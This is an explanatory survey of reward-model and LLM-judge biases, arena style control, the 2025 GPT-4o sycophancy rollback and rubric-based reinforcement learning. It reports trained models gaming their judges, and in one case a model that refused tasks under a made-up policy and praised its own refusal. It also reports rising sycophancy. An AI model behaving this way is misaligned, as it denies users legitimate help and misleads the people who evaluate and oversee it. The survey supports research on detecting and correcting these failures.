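The length formula did about as well as the reward models. The judges were language models simulating human raters, and they may be biased toward long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the result. When the researchers sampled eight WebGPT answers from the original model and kept the longest, the results were longer than those from length-only training (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length had evidently changed the answers in other ways. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented padding by repetition, which left adding description as the easiest way to lengthen an answer.

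Human raters preferred longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer WebGPT answer would match their choice 55.7% of the time. But the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most pairs of answers, and that their confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including many that were wrong.

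Removing the imbalance had mixed results. When long and short answers won equally often in the Stack Exchange data, the model wrote much shorter answers, averaging 148 tokens, and beat the standard version 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change produced a reward model barely better than chance. Those judgements seem to have contained little besides length that it could learn from.

### Confident wording that hid mistakes

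*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied human judgements of language models' answers. The researchers had models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They told some of the models to sound cautious and others to sound authoritative, without telling the crowdworkers who then checked the answers for errors. The experiment covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 sets of ratings, including quality checks. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

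| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, which reversed the true order of the three groups. Their instructions had told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so a clear written rule was not enough to counteract the effect of tone.

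The researchers' own checks are imperfect because they knew what they were testing and had only a modest number of answers for each instruction. They noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they found fewer errors in them, but it doesn't explain why crowdworkers found more.

More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be only because good answers sound more assertive. In a separate experiment on 900 answers, raters gave scores from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while other raters recorded specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. When raters checked for errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely. Guidelines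 can therefore shift raters' attention towards substance, even if they can't make them notice every mistake. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested crowdworkers, experts and language models on deliberately flawed answers, and found that factual errors sometimes lowered an answer's rating less than brevity or bad grammar did.

### How few examples it takes to teach a taste for lists

Bold text and emojis are easier to study than confidence, because a researcher can remove them without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for several features of style in *From Lists to Emojis*, with 200 pairs of answers for each. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 87% and the version with a list 76%.

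Reward models varied more. One chose bold text in 98% of pairs but was neutral about lists. Another picked the version with emojis only 15% of the time. A version of that second model, retrained to remove several known biases but not formatting bias, chose lists more often than the original did, 84% of the time against 68.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also analyzed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. People also favored bold text and lists, though generally less strongly than GPT-4 did, and did not share its preference for emojis and links.

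The next experiment tested how easily a reward model picks up such a preference. The researchers took a set of up to 71,600 comparisons and removed the examples containing the feature they were studying. A reward model trained on the rest preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. Even 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, raised it to 71.5%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

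The preference for lists was unusually easy to learn from the added pairs, because the two answers in each pair differed only in the list. Ordinary ratings are noisier, and a hundred of them would probably have less effect. Still, even a small batch collected under a guideline that recommends lists could have a disproportionately large effect. Filtering the data also didn't reliably prevent the bias. When the researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 on choices made by these reward models, Llama 3 used more lists and bold text than before, even when the choices came from the reward model trained on cleaned data.

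### What newer reward models get wrong

Developers have since worked hard to reduce length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether they had succeeded, using one older reward model and four at or near the top of a standard ranking. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a wordy correct answer of about 480 words. The older model scored correct answers above wrong ones more often when the correct answers were wordy. Several newer models were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity and seem to have overcorrected.

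Confidence was a more consistent problem. The researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models preferred the one without the phrase, although a sensible judge would prefer the one that admitted doubt. When only the correct answer included the phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Reward models, including recent ones, thus show a bias that closely resembles the human one Hosking and colleagues described in 2023, although InstructGPT's hedge about the cannonball suggests that instructions can also make a model hedge too much.

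The five reward models also rewarded agreement with the user. When a wrong suggestion from the user was added to questions the models could answer correctly, they favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining the reward models. They identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones and removed it before the reward model produced its score. This reduced the penalty on hedging and left average accuracy on a broad test at 70.1%. A similar correction for length lowered accuracy slightly, to 69.3%. The method did not work for agreement with users, because any change that lowered the scores for agreeing with users who were wrong also lowered the scores for agreeing with users who were right.

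Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model with a current reward model and subtracted points for each token. The heaviest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither happened without the penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage.

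This result comes from one small model and one reward model. At least part of it arises because hedges take up tokens, so dropping them reduces the length penalty. The effect on flattery is less clear. On Reddit posts where other users thought the poster was in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that model replies taking the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, but they found no significant change in flattery in the training experiment.

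The usual tests would not reveal such a trade, because they score a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while a language model trained with it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that the same test results can come from a clean correction, a new bias or a correction that removes something useful. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough to distinguish these cases. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward and then measuring the length, confidence and flattery of its answers together.

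### Style control and the Llama 4 dispute

Chatbot Arena has a similar problem. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking, which a model can climb by giving answers that are better or that only look better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site, introduced a method called style control to estimate the effects of style and content separately.

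The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, here with a score for each model instead of each answer. Style control adds several measurements to every vote, covering the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For length, the measurement is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens scores 0.02 against one of 500, while 40 tokens against 20 scores 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then puts the four measurements on a common scale and estimates the models' scores and the effect of each style feature at the same time:

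log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + (style effects × style differences)

The final ranking uses only the models' scores. In effect, it estimates who would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally good one. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the estimated effect of lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be long, so this estimate included some of the effect of length.

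Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and its answers are typically one unit longer but have the same formatting. The log-odds of a 60% win rate are 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%, so most of A's lead would be due to length. Among real models, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th with style control, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

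In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. But the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download. LMArena, which by then ran the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and many of them showed long, chatty answers full of emojis. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at about 32nd.

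With style control, the experimental version had fallen only to fifth, so the four measurements accounted for little of the gap between second place and 32nd. The experimental version may have given better answers, or its appeal may have come from things the method did not count, such as enthusiasm. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emojis and to the emotional tone of an answer, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. But the regression can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure, so a developer can always find an attractive one that it leaves out.

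Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For example, a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better. The regression could attribute part of that improvement to length and give the model too low a score.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

Arena votes affect a ranking, but OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from its own users in training the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In its first account of what went wrong, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this account "relatively thin". He thought much better of the second, published on 2 May, and compared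 it to a good report on a service outage.

According to that second account, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI still considers users' votes a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company also said ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make flattery worse in some cases.

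The update passed its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users. In such trials, OpenAI normally looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of vote that had just become a training signal. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering people, that approval would have counted as a success in the trial.

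OpenAI's expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem. They talk with each new model at length and judge whether it feels right. Their checks did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

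The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before release and would let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and even if user trials looked good.

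Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the votes, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the votes and how much from weakening the main reward signal. There is better evidence that the tests failed, since OpenAI reports that the results were favourable and that it released the model because of them.

### When style is part of the value

People may be right to reward style. Headings help someone repairing a bicycle find the next step, and a kind reply can do some good even if it contains no more information than a curt one. When GPT-5 came out with a cooler tone, many users missed GPT-4o's warmth. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative, and the raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiments preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem. These preferences are sensible, and a developer who trained a model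 to disregard them would make it worse.

A vote won by formatting is not necessarily mistaken. Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs show that bold text by itself changes a judge's choice, but they can't show whether it also makes the answer easier to use. Arena votes can't show this either, because they record only which answer people liked. Testing it would require an experiment in which people follow the same instructions with and without a list, and researchers record how quickly and accurately they finish.

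The evidence is much clearer where researchers know which answer is right. Hosking and colleagues showed that a confident tone made people miss factual errors, and Fein and colleagues showed that reward models could rank a correct answer lower because it expressed doubt. A confident tone may be pleasant or convenient for readers, but in these cases it made judgments of correctness less accurate.

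Other tests try to extend this to answers that are not simply right or wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an answer as a vague overview of many topics, and then as a precise answer of about the same length, so a judge's preference for the vague version can't be due to length. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes pairs in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, and keeps those where people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that chooses the longer answer in these pairs gives more weight to length and formatting than people did. This test depends on sound human verdicts, though, and on questions of fact those verdicts may depend on which answer sounded more confident.

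Tone has to be tested over a longer period. Someone who asks whether to leave a steady job may be delighted by an answer that calls the plan brave, but may think differently of it six months later. A thumbs-up records only the immediate reaction. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would at least measure whether people still valued the warmth after acting on the advice.

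## Checklists used as reward

Length, headings and a confident tone can raise an answer's score partly because an overall score leaves the judge free to decide what counts. A rubric limits that freedom by splitting the judgement into separate criteria. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an LLM judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the results become the reward. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow worked similarly, but the same 23 rules covered every conversation, whereas many developers now use a new rubric for every request.

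### From a request to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied the method to about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. They first had OpenAI models write a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. Each criterion was labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

The model in training, which had 7 billion parameters, then wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini acted as the LLM judge and decided which criteria each answer met. A weighted sum turned those verdicts into a reward:

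reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between long and short rubrics. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria had a weight of 0.9, and an answer met them by avoiding the mistake. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

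One of the science questions is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The two essential criteria in its rubric are choosing ethanol and explaining that ethanol is polar while benzene is not. The rubric also has three important criteria, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that chose benzene but met every other criterion would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that chose ethanol, explained polarity and avoided the pitfall but met no other criteria would score only 0.55.

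*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a checklist reward can be hacked, because a model can miss the critical criterion and recover the lost reward from easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only when an answer meets all of them.

### One overall mark

A developer could instead ask the judge for a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues tried this both without a rubric and with the rubric in the judge's prompt. The version with the rubric did best of all, ahead of the weighted sum. It scored up to 31% higher than the version without a rubric on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The rubric seems to have helped by specifying what to look for, while the judge seems to have weighed the points better than fixed weights did.

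The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more reliable evidence because the questions have known answers. GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the model in training and graded its HealthBench answers, so the model could have learned to produce answers that this particular judge scores highly.

A further experiment trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. In each case the judge gave one overall mark.

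| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, so some of the benefit credited to rubrics probably comes from the expert knowledge behind them. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether a response is concise, did worse than criteria written for each question.

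### A poem about the moon

Creative writing has no reference answer that determines what is good. If a user asks for a short poem about the moon, for example, a model might turn the request into four equally weighted criteria: the poem must be about the moon, have eight lines, rhyme and name a season.

One answer begins "The moon is round, the moon is bright, / It shines on winter every night" and continues in the same style for six more lines. It meets all four criteria and scores 1.0. Another has nine unrhymed lines about a nurse who walks home in autumn and mistakes the moon for a lit window in her own house. It's a much better poem, but it meets only two criteria and scores 0.5.

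Marking down the nine-line poem would be fair if the user had asked for eight rhyming lines, but these requirements came from the rubric. The doggerel meets them without being a good poem. Such criteria are attractive because a judge can check them reliably. A criterion such as "contains a fresh image" would come closer to what makes a poem good, but the judge would have to decide what is fresh, and the checklist was meant to replace that kind of judgement.

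A checklist can also favor a factually wrong answer. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose correct answer is "Canberra", where a wrong answer scores higher because it meets two criteria about style.

### How training magnifies one tick

Gunjal and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same request. It gives each answer an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training pushes the answer up or down. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the formula:

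advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four poems about the moon. Three miss one criterion each and score 0.75, and the doggerel scores 1.0. The average is 0.8125 and the standard deviation is about 0.108. The doggerel therefore has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

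The size of the gap between scores doesn't affect the advantages. If the rubric had 40 criteria and three poems missed one each, the scores would be 0.975 and 1.0, but the advantages would not change. If one answer in a group of 16 meets one more criterion than the other 15, which are tied, its advantage is +3.87. If the nine-line poem were grouped with three pieces of doggerel, its advantage would be −1.73.

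The advantage applies to every word of an answer, so when the doggerel scores higher because it contains the word "winter", training also makes its flat rhymes more likely. Over many requests, the effects on features unrelated to the criteria should roughly cancel out. But if poems that meet every criterion tend to be dull, the model will also learn to write dull poems.

When every poem in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Once the model reliably writes eight rhyming lines that mention a season, training on this rubric can no longer improve its poems.

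Pass-or-fail rewards more often give every answer in a group the same score, which is an argument for rubrics. If a model passes 10% of the time, all eight answers in a group will fail 43% of the time. Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that combined search results with criteria drawn from expert judgements. Scores differed within 44% of groups under this reward, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward.

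### Credit the answer had not earned

A rubric score can rise because answers improve or because the judge makes more mistakes in the model's favour. To tell these apart, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

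Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited. The table shows the weighted share of that credit that all three outside judges rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept rising while the outside judges' levelled off, so by the end most of the new credit it gave was undeserved by their scoring. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge, so their HealthBench result may also include some undeserved credit.

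The mistakes were of three types. In 36%, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. If a criterion for the moon poem required a season that changes how the moonlight looks, a judge might give credit for the word "winter" alone. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

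### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

More accurate judging did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to answers from the same model before training. The three outside judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

The judges also rated both models' answers on seven-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. During training, the answers became much longer and included more factual claims, more of them false.

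One possible reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. These criteria made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that checked whether claims were true or something undesirable was absent made up only 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should contain, but can't list every way it could be misleading or long-winded. Gunjal and colleagues had similar trouble with pitfall criteria. Removing these from their rubrics did not change the HealthBench score, and the team suspected that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to be useful.

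Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria. They also ran each setup only once. The judges that worked without rubrics were language models too, but such judges usually favour longer answers, so a bias towards length is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter ones. These judges preferred the earlier model in all four main experiments, although training with the more accurate judge reduced the loss in quality.

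### Vague criteria and precise targets

A broad criterion such as "helpful, factual and clear" omits almost nothing, but Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) point out in *PReMISE* that it can reward well-written answers containing made-up facts. In their example, a customer asks about returning an electronic device, and a fluent answer promises 60 days when the shop's policy allows 30. A judge given only that criterion may give this answer a high mark.

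Roy and colleagues tested how easily criteria could be exploited. One model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and DeepSeek-V3 marked them from 0 to 10. Another model, which did not see the marks, then checked whether the answers that scored at least 7 were genuine. With the researchers' original criteria, 46.4% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then edited the criteria, for example by listing features that should earn no credit or capping the mark for answers with a particular fault. The success rate fell to 36.0%, and judges agreed with one another almost as much as before. These rates are approximate, since human annotators confirmed only about 73% of the successful attacks in a sample.

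More detailed criteria were not always harder to exploit. The original criteria were easier to exploit than another method's set of four general ones, against which 33% of attacks succeeded. Roy and colleagues think the precise wording of the original criteria gave the attacker a clear target. But a different set, which averaged about three criteria, was easier to exploit than either, with 52% of attacks succeeding. Roy and colleagues did not train a model on any of these criteria, so it's unclear how much the edits would reduce reward hacking in practice.

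Models that write their own rubrics tend to choose general qualities. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, used a benchmark of answer pairs that are difficult to tell apart. GPT-OSS-120B chose the better answer 59.0% of the time with rubrics it had written itself and 83.1% of the time with rubrics written by people. The researchers explain that the model's rubrics listed qualities such as clarity and completeness, which both answers often had. People wrote criteria that separated the two answers, such as whether a safety warning was present.

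### Why rubrics are still useful

A reward model can learn to favor lists without anyone noticing until the tuned model overuses them. With a rubric, a developer can trace a high score to the criteria that produced it, then delete or rewrite the faulty ones. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give this as a main reason for using rubrics, along with finer control over what training rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues could calculate how little weight went to avoiding errors only because the criteria were written down.

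Reading a rubric is an unreliable way to judge it. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked language models which version was better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time when given only the text of HealthBench rubrics, and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version.

They also developed a test for unnecessary criteria. A model writes the best answer it can while breaking a criterion, then edits the answer to meet that criterion, and a judge compares the two versions. For the moon poem, the model would write the best nine-line poem it could and then cut it to eight lines. If the shorter poem is no better, the developer can drop the criterion.

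*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence that rubric training can produce real improvements. The study trained a model to write research plans, using goals and criteria that another model had extracted from scientific papers. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans, and they preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals. They also approved 84% of the criteria. When several leading models used the rubrics to grade plans for research goals in medicine and other fields, the scores showed relative improvements of 12% to 22%.

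Two features of the training may explain why this worked better than the medical experiments. The judge gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general requirements, including that it was specific and had no overlooked flaws. The researchers also strictly limited the length of the final plan because plans had become much longer in early trials. They had expected plans to grow, since a longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion.

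### Telling a better answer from a learned trick

A higher score from the training judge may mean that the model has improved or that it has learned to exploit that judge, so researchers have a different model score the answers again. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, on questions unlike those in the training data, with a stronger judge from another model family. It records the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the outside judge doesn't, and how far the training judge's scores exceed the outside judge's, a gap that is a sign of reward hacking when it widens.

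The paper also tracks the reward on the training task, because a remedy could narrow the gap just by slowing the model's learning. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the paper's remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

Re-scoring against the same rubric reveals mistakes by the judge but not omissions in the rubric, so Mahmoud and colleagues also asked for verdicts without a rubric. Real judges have many biases at once, so it can be hard to tell which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so they can see when a model starts to exploit them.

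Mahmoud and colleagues also used a test that needs no outside judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubrics require. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time the outside judges' scores peaked. The training judge's rewards showed no sign of this peak.

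Outside judges can have the same weaknesses as the training judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B's judgements as the standard, trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them, and used these smaller judges to train other models. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the models trained on their scores eventually earned nearly perfect rewards from them but did worse when GPT-OSS-120B scored them.

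Liu and colleagues gave the largest of these judges rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each request. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement, but models trained with the judge still exploited its mistakes.

Judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to solve the problem, because GPT-OSS-120B also gave high scores to models trained with them. One of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. It scored above much larger models, including Gemini 2.5. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training.

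The researchers inspected about 100 of the model's answers and found that it consistently refused to do the task, citing a made-up policy against the request and adding a passage that praised the refusal. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target this behavior, but the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still failed to detect it.

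## Expert writing that a standard rubric marked down

A judge's taste in prose is easier to test when an expert has already written a good answer to the same request. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta built such a test from published computer-science papers in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They removed one section from each paper (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) and had a language model write a replacement from the rest. The replacement had to stay within about 15% of the original's length. In early trials without that limit, models wrote two or three times as much as the human authors and tended to score higher for it.

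Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The researchers told the judge to act as a reviewer for a leading machine-learning conference, pick the better piece of writing, and not assume that either version was the original. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it picked the same version twice. The machine-written section won between 63.5% and 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Those percentages match 33 and 44 wins out of 52, the number of sections in the researchers' smallest set of papers, so they probably come from only 13 papers.

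Language models tend to favour their own answers, which Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists as a known fault of LLM judges. This bias can't explain the whole result, because the machine text won a majority in every pairing of writer and judge.

The researchers then had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a separate rubric for each paper. With those rubrics, the machine-written section scored higher than the human-written one in every comparison.

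### Why the rubric preferred breadth

The starting instructions look sensible. They require four to six weighted criteria that name the concrete claims, methods and results a strong section must convey, and exclude criteria that could apply to any paper. The judge scores the section from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program then takes the weighted average and deducts points if the section is too long or too short.

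Suppose such a rubric has four equally weighted criteria for an introduction. A human author has explained why the problem matters and left the datasets and results for later. A model has fitted in a little of everything. The scores are invented:

| Criterion | Human introduction | Machine introduction |
|---|---|---|
| States the problem | 10 | 8 |
| Describes the method | 4 | 9 |
| Names the datasets | 1 | 9 |
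| Reports the main results | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The human introduction serves the purpose of an introduction better than the machine's does, but it scores more than four points lower. Li and colleagues found that their first rubrics had this effect because they were long checklists of the paper's contents. They rewarded a "mini-paper" inside every section and marked down human authors for details they had left out on purpose. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied were biased in a similar way.

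Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed general list. That seems to conflict with the result here, but the tasks differ. A weak answer to a science question will miss some of the facts, so a list of those facts separates good answers from bad ones. A model that fills a gap in a paper already has nearly all the facts in front of it and can copy them in. Experts stand out by choosing which facts to use, and a list of what the passage should contain can't measure that choice.

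### Learning a rubric from expert writing

The researchers kept revising the instructions until the resulting rubrics, which they call expert-aligned rubrics, favoured the human text. In the first trial, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the competing sections, generated a rubric for each one and scored both versions. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then received the current instructions, the scores and the judge's one-line reasons, with the worst failures first. It was asked to revise the instructions so that the human sections gained ground "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A word limit forced it to consolidate criteria instead of adding new ones each time.

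The training examples came from eight papers, and five others were held out for testing. Over seven revisions, the average score for human sections in the held-out papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0, still only about half marks, while the average for machine sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. Most of the change came from lower scores for the machine sections. The human sections moved ahead at the fourth revision, and their lead peaked at 2.76 points at the fifth.

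The best set of instructions gives 35–40% of the weight to "scope discipline", which means keeping out material that belongs in another section. One minor lapse caps that criterion at 5, and many results in the wrong place cap it at 2. At a weight of 40%, an introduction capped at 2 can't score above 6.8 overall, even with full marks for everything else. The instructions also describe omission as a virtue. They produced much the same criteria for every paper, although the starting version had forbidden generic criteria.

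Some of the new rules are as crude as the old ones. One treats any mention of the writers' own method in a related-work section as an immediate critical failure. *Aligning Autoresearch* names its own method in that section and explains how it improves on earlier work. Plenty of good papers do the same, because readers want to know how the new work differs. Eight training papers were probably too few to show this exception.

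### Training a writer against the rubrics

Li and colleagues next trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on about 2,240 missing sections from 561 papers. They used the group comparison method described earlier for checklist rewards, with 16 attempts at each section and a much larger Qwen model as judge. After one round of training, they learned new rubrics against the improved model to catch its remaining faults, then trained it on both sets. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations while another learns to detect them.

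The loop is supposed to stop when no revision can produce rubrics that favour the human text, but the researchers stopped earlier, after two rounds of training. They then learned a third set of rubrics and used it only for testing. GPT-5.6 judged the final results, and the table scales them so that the human original always scores 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
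| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

In the first round, Qwen improved only on the rubrics it had trained on, where it overtook the human authors. Its score fell from 10.4 to 7.0 on the second set and did not change on the third. Li and colleagues therefore rank each writer by its lowest score. The trained Qwen model comes first on that ranking with 9.6, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4.

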